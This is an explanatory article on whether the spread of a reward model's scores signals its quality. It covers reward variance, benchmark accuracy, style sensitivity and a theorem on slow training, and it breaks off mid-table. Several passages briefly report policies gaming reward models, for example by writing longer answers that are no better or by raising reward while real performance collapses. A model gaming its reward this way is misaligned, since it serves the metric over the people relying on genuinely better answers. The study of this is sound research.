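# Score dispersion as a signal of reward model quality

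## What is a reward model, and what does the spread of its scores measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score, as an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models need this score because programs can't check many of the qualities people want in a response, such as tact or clarity. They collect human or AI judgements on a sample of responses and train the reward model to predict them. They then use the reward model in place of the judges to score far more responses than anyone could read.

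Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally optimise the language model by sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The language model being trained, or the one whose responses a reward model scores, is called the policy.

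### From preference pairs to scores

The usual training data are pairs. A judge sees two responses to one prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, without giving either a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that a judge prefers A. If r_A is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for each pair as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower.

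The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the labels do not fix a zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the loss nor any ranking within that prompt, though it can substantially affect comparisons between prompts. The labels fix the unit only loosely. Once a network orders its training pairs correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all the score gaps, so the final scale depends on how long training ran, how strongly the developers constrained the network and how often the judges disagreed. Whether the score gaps can be read as probabilities is a separate question of calibration.

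Some reward models learn from numerical ratings instead of pairs. A general language model can also serve as a reward model when prompted to write a grade, which is called LLM-as-a-judge.

### What the scores are for

In best-of-N selection, the simpler use, the policy samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N selection, however close together its scores are.

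Policy-gradient training samples responses, scores them, and shifts the policy's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more probable. It maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In the basic version, a response that beats the average by 2 gets twice the weight in the update as one that beats it by 1. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters as well as the order of the scores, and very small gaps can make training slow.

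### The claim and its appeal

One rule of thumb is that a reward model whose scores vary more is better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. *POCA* (2026), a paper on image generators that must render legible text, compares a reward signal based on text recognition (OCR) with two others, CLIP and HPS. The OCR scores have a much wider interval between the 20th and 80th percentiles, and the paper concludes that OCR is the "more informative and discriminative" signal of difficulty for ordering the training examples. OCR may well be the better signal, but the wider interval is evidence for this only if the three scores share a unit.

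The spread of a reward model's scores is an appealing signal of quality because a model that gives every response 0.5 carries no information about which is better. Razin and colleagues use the fact that the variance of the scores equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Variance therefore measures how far apart the model scores responses. But squaring a difference removes its sign, so variance doesn't show whether the better response scored higher. A larger spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is better at telling good responses from bad ones.

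### Four quantities that share a name

Papers on reward models use "variance" for at least four different quantities, and whether a high value is a good sign or a warning depends on the quantity.

Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores that one reward model gives to the responses one policy samples for one prompt. "Spread" refers to reward variance unless otherwise specified. It depends on both the reward model and the policy. For example, after rescaling, the same reward model, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, had an average reward variance of 0.500 on responses from one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and 0.261 on responses from another.

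Variance across prompts measures how much the average score differs from one prompt to another. A model may score most answers to an easy factual question near 5 and most answers to a request for a poem near −2. A single variance computed over all the scores mixes these differences in averages with the differences among responses to the same prompt. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) separates the two and treats a larger within-prompt share as the better training signal. For a reward built from rubric points on medical prompts, that share rises from 9.2% with two responses per prompt to 17.3% with 32. One would expect almost exactly this rise from dividing by n instead of n − 1 when computing each prompt's variance, so most of it probably comes from the estimator and not the reward.

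A third quantity is the variance across repeated scorings of one response. For a trained reward model with a numerical output, it is close to zero. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three such models on a different type of GPU and at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. Language models acting as judges are less consistent because they sample their answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave the same 29 response pairs to two older OpenAI models 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski average ten draws per response for this kind of judge. Rewording a response can add further variance, which *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) measures separately by comparing the variance across versions with the same meaning to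 the variance across exact repeats.

The last kind of spread is the variance in the scores that an ensemble of reward models gives the same response. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward models that share a frozen Gemma-2B-IT network and differ only in their separately trained output layers, and measures uncertainty by the variance of their scores. A wide spread here means that the models score the same response very differently, which is close to the opposite of one model discriminating well between responses.

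Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, provides a way to estimate several such components together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that grade learners' writing. The method divides the variance into a part for the responses, which it counts as signal, and parts for the grading instruction, the judge model, their interactions and the repeated runs. The paper notes that agreement between runs generalises only to the one instruction and judge used. The signal part can still include systematic error, because it contains any difference between responses that persists across instructions and judges. A bias towards long answers shared by all the judges would therefore count as signal.

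### Why raw variances are not comparable

Take four invented scores for responses A to D, and suppose that D is truly the best and A the worst.

| Response | Score | Score × 10 | Score × −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 9 | −0.9 |
| D | 1.2 | 12 | −1.2 |
| Variance | 0.145 | 14.5 | 0.145 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive constant c multiplies their variance by c² without changing any ranking. For example, multiplying by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold. Reversing the sign of every score reverses every ranking, but the variance stays the same.

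Real reward models differ in scale by more than this. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every single-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Over the tokens that all ten share, the variance of the scores ranged from under 0.001 for ArmoRM to 11.99 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. A later version of the Skywork model, from the same developer and with the same base model, had a variance of 1.02 and ranked two places higher on RewardBench, a leaderboard based on ranking accuracy. The highest-ranked of the ten had a variance of 0.19, and the lowest-ranked had 1.96. Across all ten, the rank correlation between leaderboard place and variance was about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. One-word answers to one prompt are a narrow test,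 but they are enough to show that a model's raw variance mostly reflects the arbitrary units of its scores.

The standard remedy is to normalise the scores. Razin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, computed each reward model's mean and standard deviation over all 5,000 scores, then subtracted the mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation. Every model then has a pooled variance of 1, but the share of it that lies within prompts still differs between models. A normalised reward variance of 0.63 means that roughly 63% of a model's variation is among responses to the same prompt. Normalisation removes differences in units, but the resulting variance still doesn't measure how well a model tells better responses from worse ones. The reward model that served as ground truth in their main experiment had a normalised variance of 0.256, while five imperfect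 models trained on its preferences had between 0.314 and 0.630.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which means two extreme responses set the scale for all the others. *DARC* (2026) standardises each model's scores prompt by prompt. This is sensible for combining several scorers, but it gives every prompt the same variance under every model and so removes any differences in spread.

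Some training algorithms also normalise by prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. As *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains, the division makes the updates from low-variance prompts larger. It enlarges noise along with signal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, gives an example. If the only hit in a group is an item that one of 40 people named, the tiny standard deviation gives that single vote the same weight in training as a hit on an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case and reports that other runs with the same scaling trained normally.

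### Splitting a score into its parts

All these schemes leave one thing alone, which is the make-up of the variation. A simple model of a score shows why that is the part that counts:

score = a + b × quality + c × nuisance + error

The constant a is the offset. The slope b is the model's discrimination, the amount the score changes when quality changes by one unit. The nuisance feature is anything reproducible that is unrelated to quality, and c is the model's sensitivity to it. Length is the usual example. Word frequency is another, since Christian and colleagues found that most of their ten models gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. The error is the rest of the score, which changes from run to run in a judge that samples its answers but stays the same in a trained reward model unless someone retrains it.

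If the error is unrelated to the other parts, the variance of the score is:

Var(score) = b² Var(quality) + c² Var(nuisance) + 2bc Cov(quality, nuisance) + Var(error)

Only the first term is desirable. Suppose that quality and nuisance are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Reward model X has b = 1, c = 0.2 and an error variance of 0.1, so quality accounts for 88% of its total variance of 1.14. Reward model Y has b = 1, c = 2 and an error variance of 1, so quality accounts for 17% of its total variance of 6. Y's scores have more than five times the variance of X's, but if all the parts are normally distributed, X orders about 89% of random pairs correctly and Y about 63%. Normalising each model's scores would divide its b, c and error by the same number, so these accuracies would not change.

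If longer answers also tend to be better in the sample, with a correlation of 0.5, the covariance term raises Y's variance from 6 to 8, and the extra 2 can't be attributed to quality or length alone. A model with b = 0 and no error, which responds only to length, would then correlate with quality at 0.5 and look moderately competent until a policy learned to write longer answers that were no better. If the correlation is negative, the term lowers the variance, and a model can show little spread because its sensitivities to quality and length partly cancel.

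In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same decomposition, with a slope times the true utility, plus an offset, plus a remainder. They let the slope and offset vary by prompt. They treat the remainder as noise in the mathematics, but stress that it is a fixed function of the response that a policy can learn to exploit. They argue that "what matters is not variance per se" but its source. They had two reward models score eight answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". An early Skywork model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, both correct, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who is incorrect. ArmoRM gave the same three answers 0.084, 0.032 and 0.035. The scales differ by a factor of hundreds, but both models scored Sock above Farah, and in both the gap between the two correct answers was far larger than the gap between Farah and Sock.

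The scores alone could not have shown this, because infinitely many combinations of b, c and error can produce the same variance. Telling them apart requires information from outside the model, such as labels of which answers are correct, pairs matched for length, or a second scoring of the same responses.

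## How are reward models usually evaluated, and how well do those tests predict results?

The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy. Evaluators collect prompts that each have a response they know to be better and one they know to be worse. They have the reward model score both and count how often the better response scores higher. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write this as:

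Accuracy = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r)]

D is the test set, x a prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap between two scores. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48, the same sentence with "entanglement" wrongly replacing "superposition" at 4.47, and a longer wrong version at 4.66. The first comparison counts as a full success, just as it would with a gap of 10, although a gap of 0.01 implies a preference probability of only 50.2% under the Bradley–Terry formula. Accuracy therefore avoids the unit problems of raw variance, but it can't distinguish a model that is barely right from one that is right by a wide margin. This limitation can matter for policy-gradient training, though not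 for best-of-N selection.

### How the main benchmarks are built

*RewardBench*, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Many of the pairs set a strong language model's answer against a weak one's, so the two answers differ in more than quality. According to the leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face, the chosen texts in one chat subset average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646. A reward model that simply preferred longer answers would do well on that subset, though in some others the rejected texts are longer. The maintainers have since frozen the leaderboard, and they warn that many of the top models were trained on contaminated data.

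RM-Bench controls for style. In most of its pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains an error. Each response appears in three versions: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the chosen response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the rejected response has the more elaborate style. The best of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it scored 28.4%, while guessing would give 50%.

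The underlying answers are the same at all three levels, so the drop in accuracy from 89.0% to 46.6% mostly reflects sensitivity to style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that this sensitivity can change almost independently of the ability to judge content. Its training intervention raised a reward model's hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% and lowered its easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%, while normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%.

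*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 responses sampled from one language model. The second part is closer to how a reward model is used, because the responses all come from the same policy and the errors are ones it made naturally. On the votes, the best dedicated reward model agreed with users 66.6% of the time. People disagree with one another about such answers, so a score near 100% is unrealistic.

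RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unreleased questions that people asked chatbots. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones. The correct response must outscore all three, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scored the correct response above each incorrect one 90% of the time, independently, would get 73%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 on staying on topic. With 160 prompts, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

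Language models that act as judges can lose points here when their scores have too little spread. Malik and colleagues had them rate responses from 1 to 10 and found that they tended to give several candidates the same rating. A correct response earns half a point if it ties for first place with one other, and a quarter of a point in a four-way tie. Exact ties therefore lower accuracy, but any gap above zero avoids this loss.

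The best scores on RewardBench 2 have risen slowly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led Malik and colleagues' 2025 table with 84.1%. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* reports 85.0% for its own best system, which prompts a general language model with structured evaluation instructions. The Skywork model still scores higher on RM-Bench, with 92.8% against 91.5%.

Newer benchmarks mostly apply the same idea to new material. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow a particular user's preferences, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) covers long research reports. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also lists a benchmark for long documents that varies where the error occurs in the text.

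### The Ties subset: wanted and unwanted spread

The sixth domain of RewardBench 2 scores reward models partly on the size of the gaps between their scores. Its 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several equally correct answers. A reward model earns credit if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. The domain's score is a weighted combination of the two.

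Here are some invented scores for the rainbow prompt. The gap between correct and incorrect answers is the lowest score among the correct ones minus the highest score among the incorrect ones.

| | Model P | Model P ÷ 10 | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 4.2 | 0.42 | 9 |
| Green (correct) | 4.0 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Violet (correct) | 3.9 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2 |
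| Grey (incorrect) | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Gap between correct and incorrect | 2.9 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Spread among correct answers | 0.3 | 0.03 | 6 |
| Variance of all five scores | 2.37 | 0.024 | 10 |
| All correct answers on top? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap larger than spread? | Yes | Yes | No |

Model Q has the largest variance and is the only one to fail the second condition. Dividing P's scores by 10 divides their variance by 100 but doesn't change P's result on either condition, because both sides of the comparison shrink by the same factor. A model that gave all five answers the same score would fail both conditions, and so would the early Skywork model on the Wimbledon question.

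When a score is split into quality, nuisance and error, all correct answers have the same quality, so any spread among their scores must come from nuisance features or error. The gap between correct and incorrect answers also includes the effect of quality. The second condition therefore compares signal with noise within one model, which total variance can't do. Malik and colleagues explain that this matters in RLHF because the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards one correct answer over another. Favouring one correct answer over another would make the policy's responses less diverse.

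The method requires someone to know which answers are correct and equally good, which is feasible for rainbow colours but much harder for essays. The second condition also depends on the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, so a prompt with seven correct answers is harder to pass than one with two, even if the model is equally noisy on both.

A model's score on Ties can be well above or below its overall score. The judge LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored 90.6% on Ties and 80.5% overall, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B scored 67.4% on Ties and 75.5% overall. Training data greatly affected the Ties scores of Malik and colleagues' own models. The best reward models they built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4% with one preference dataset, 56.0% with another, and 87.6% with both combined.

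### Predicting best-of-N results

A benchmark score is useful if it predicts what happens when someone uses the reward model. There is good evidence that it does for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests, which included mathematics, coding and factual questions. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the response the model scored highest. The average quality of the selected responses correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

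The correlation is strong partly because of the study's design. The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, and correlations are higher over wide ranges. The researchers also tried stronger policies but set them aside, because so many of the 16 responses were already correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation is likely to be weaker when choosing among a few good reward models for a strong policy.

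Results in a specialised field look weaker too, though the sample is small. *PRMB* (2026) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their success at selecting replies in counselling dialogues. The rank correlation was 0.63 for RewardBench 2 (p ≈ 0.067) and 0.70 for the paper's own counselling benchmark. The paper measured success by word-level similarity to a reference counsellor's reply, which is a rough guide to quality.

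### Predicting training results

In 2024, Wen, Lou and colleagues noted in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models were commonly evaluated by their accuracy on a fixed preference dataset, and that it was still an open question whether this accuracy predicts performance.

Frick and colleagues tested this with real users. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-scored response to each prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-ranked response became the rejected one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour chosen responses without using scores during training. They then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes.

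The policies ended up between 1172 and 1216 on the site's rating scale. The untrained model had 1178, so four of the nine reward models gave no measurable improvement or a slight decline. Accuracy on the human votes in PPE was the best predictor of these ratings, and the paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the ratings. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, possibly because policies exploit whatever a reward model judges badly. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. This correlation is unreliable because the models were all selected from near the top of RewardBench, which narrowed their range of scores, but the benchmark did not help in choosing among them.

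This experiment couldn't have detected any benefit from score spread. The reward models affected training only through how they ranked the responses, so multiplying all the scores by 100 would have produced the same nine policies.

Liu and colleagues instead trained policies on four reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policies' performance had a correlation of 0.55 with the reward models' scores on RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 with their scores on RewardBench (p = 0.51). The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in each of three task areas, so the points aren't independent. They also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, and although they had a reason, this makes the 0.55 less convincing.

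Malik and colleagues ran a larger PPO experiment with 17 reward models. Every run started from the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training that policy family with DPO on the same preference data gave an average of 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
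| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores, all trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were also the best at selecting responses, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training, so "different lineage" here means a fairly small difference. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own model family, but that doesn't establish why training went badly. The finding comes from one policy and three closely related reward models.

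Across all 17 models in the table, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72. Removing one reward model, which was trained on reversed preferences and scored 6.1%, lowers it to about 0.21. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is slightly negative, and their PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. Accuracy can identify a broken reward model, but it is little help in choosing which of several decent ones to train on. Switching to another benchmark wouldn't help much, since scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE correlated with one another at 0.89 or higher across these models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

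### Equal accuracy, opposite outcomes

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of accuracy missing a serious fault. It compares two generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences (74.1% and 74.7%), on RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%), and on PPE's human votes (65.2% and 65.1%). The RewardBench 2 figures are for pairs and leave out Ties, so they aren't comparable with leaderboard scores. *R-Align* then used each model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed during training.

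Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reward models' explanations. They measured how often a correct verdict came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, for example praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the reward models they trained with, accuracy correlated with policy results at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and its reasons match, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

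The low correlations for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B. For the six other reward models in the paper's tables, accuracy correlates with policy results at 0.81 on HelpSteer3, 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.65 on PPE. Accuracy therefore worked tolerably well for a family of similar models but did not predict the failure of RRM-32B. The stricter score correlates more strongly, at 0.90 for the same six on HelpSteer3. Its weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the benchmark's reference explanations and judged the matches. Gemini-3-Pro also scored best on this measure, although the researchers did check its judgements against human annotators.

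*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained policies with reward models of different sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### The search for a second measure

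These failures led researchers to look for other measures to report alongside accuracy. Lai and colleagues chose the quality of the explanations. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a reward model's implied confidence in the preferred response falls when the text contains typos or changes of style. A drop from 95% to 55% leaves accuracy unchanged, but the audit counts it as a loss. Razin and colleagues proposed reward variance.

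One small comparison seems to support score spread as a sign of reward model quality. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 8 billion parameters that was accurate on a fixed test but gave almost constant rewards late in training. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters kept more variation within each group of responses and produced the best policy. A third judge also kept more variation than the 8-billion-parameter judge but didn't produce the best policy. The paper measured this variation in only eight groups of four responses per judge, all at one point in training. Near-constant rewards are clearly a problem, but the comparison doesn't show that more variation is better once there is some.

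PPE includes a measure related to spread called separability, which is the share of pairs of language models that a reward model's judgements distinguish with non-overlapping confidence intervals. Separability correlated somewhat with the Chatbot Arena ratings, but less than accuracy did. This is weak evidence against dispersion, because separability measures spread between language models rather than between responses to one prompt, and because the DPO design ignored score gaps.

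Accuracy leaves out the size of the gaps between scores, but it also leaves out lineage, sensitivity to style, faulty reasoning and the match between training prompts. Any of these could explain a disappointing policy, so the weakness of accuracy is not itself evidence for dispersion. Dispersion would deserve a place beside accuracy only if it predicted results among reward models that are equally accurate on the responses the policy produces.

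The failures above also suggest different causes. The policy trained with RRM-32B had enough of a signal to raise its reward steadily, so a lack of spread is an unlikely explanation for its decline, and wider gaps might only have sped that decline up. The cause is less clear for the reward models of a different lineage. Training with one of them moved the Tulu policy only from 54.1 to 54.5, which could mean that its scores for that policy's responses were too close together for the policy to learn much, or that they favoured the wrong responses. Benchmark accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because it is measured on other models' responses and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

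## Why can a reward model with little spread be a poor teacher?

Razin and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training is slow when a reward model's scores barely differ across a policy's responses, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Ranking accuracy can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gaps between them.

### Reward variance as a measure of score gaps

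For one prompt, let y be a response sampled from the policy, r(y) its score and V the average score over all the responses the policy might give. The reward variance is:

Var = E[(r(y) − V)²]

Now sample a second response, y′, independently of the first. The average squared gap between the two scores is:

E[(r(y) − r(y′))²] = E[r(y)²] − 2·E[r(y)]·E[r(y′)] + E[r(y′)²] = 2(E[r(y)²] − V²) = 2 Var

When we expand the squared gap between two responses' rewards, the average of the middle term splits into a product because the responses are independent. Reward variance is therefore half the average squared gap, so a variance of 0.5 means a typical gap of about 1.

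Training uses the gaps between scores directly. In most of their experiments, Razin and colleagues use RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. They sample two responses per prompt, so each response's weight in the update is its score minus the other's, and a small gap gives both responses small weights.

### Why the gradient vanishes

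The gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the average score fastest, and its length shows how fast the average rises in that direction. The standard formula is:

∇V = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, and ∇log π(y) is the change in parameters that makes y more probable. Probabilities always sum to 1, so no change can make every response more probable, and the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. Subtracting the constant V from every score therefore changes nothing:

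∇V = E[(r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)]

Each response now contributes to the gradient in proportion to the difference between its score and the average score. If all the scores are equal, every difference is zero and so is the gradient.

To handle scores that are nearly equal, Razin and colleagues split the responses into two groups, those whose scores lie within a distance c of the average and those whose scores lie further away. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the further group to Var/c², so those responses can't contribute much to the gradient in total. The closer responses may be common, but each has a weight of at most c. The length of the gradient is therefore at most a constant times (Var/c² + c). Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both terms equal to Var^(1/3), so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the variance does.

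Two reward models with perfect accuracy can produce gradients of very different sizes. Suppose a policy gives two responses with a probability of 50% each and has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. The gradient for a logit is the response's probability times its score minus the average score, or 0.5 × (score − average) here. If one reward model scores the better response 1 and the worse one 0, the gradient for the better response's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the other scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which is 50 times smaller.

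A gradient that starts weak because the reward variance is small stays weak for a long time. The variance under a given reward model changes only as the policy changes, and a weak gradient changes the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues show that the variance can grow no faster than a constant times Var^(4/3).

### A lower bound on training time

These steps lead to their main theorem:

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

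The time t is how long training takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount. The average variance is the mean over the training prompts, calculated with the policy before training. The factor C depends on the chosen amount, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the maximum response length, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. A thousandfold fall in variance raises the bound tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as the reward model's scores, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much by any measure.

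The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so although low variance guarantees slow training, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training, let alone training in the right direction. Suppose a policy has 1,000 equally likely responses, each with its own logit, and half score 1 while the other half score −1. The variance is 1, the highest possible for scores in that range, yet the gradient for each logit has a magnitude of only 0.001. Real language models can learn faster than this because similar responses share parameters, but whether they do depends on the network and can't be determined from the variance.

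The bound also does not provide a threshold below which variance is too low. C includes division by eight times the square of the maximum response length, which is about 2.1 million for responses of up to 512 tokens. The theorem therefore describes how the minimum time scales but is not useful for predicting the actual time.

Multiplying every score by a constant larger than 1 raises the variance, but it may not improve training. The theorem sets such rescaling aside by assuming that all scores lie between −1 and 1. Developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses, and Razin and colleagues warn that when the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise, which the multiplication would also amplify. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the results. Their optimiser, Adam, may partly explain this, because it divides each update by the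 recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a uniform change of scale.

### Accurate models that teach slowly

The theorem depends on variance, not accuracy, and a reward model can have either without the other. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it much faster. The accurate model ranks the responses the policy is likely to produce in the right order but gives them nearly the same score. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and orders all the others wrongly. With 100 possible responses, it ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, the ones that include the good response, so its accuracy is 2%. The policy can still learn from it because it needs to find only one good response.

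These are existence proofs, and they use a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. They show that accuracy alone can't guarantee a good result, but not that reward models like these are common. The full theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracies, so at almost any level of accuracy, training is slow with some reward models and fast with others. Even the fast training with the inaccurate model can take very long if the policy almost never produces the good response at the start, because the bound on training time is inversely proportional to that response's starting probability.

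Razin and colleagues also prove that each of two reward models can be the better teacher for a different policy, even if both policies start with the same average quality. Their proof uses pairs of reward models that favour different good responses. For example, one reward model might score a single good response at 1 and everything else at −1. If a policy gives that response with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p). This is 0.75 for a policy that gives the response a quarter of the time, and 0.0004 for one that gives it once in 10,000 attempts. A reward model that favours a different good response can have low variance for the first policy and high variance for the second.

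### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth, both to label the preference data and to measure how much the policies improved. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, after replacing the response pairs for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompts with pairs sampled from the policy. They made a sixth, artificial reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts used to train the policy. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes much of the variance.

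| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Place by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
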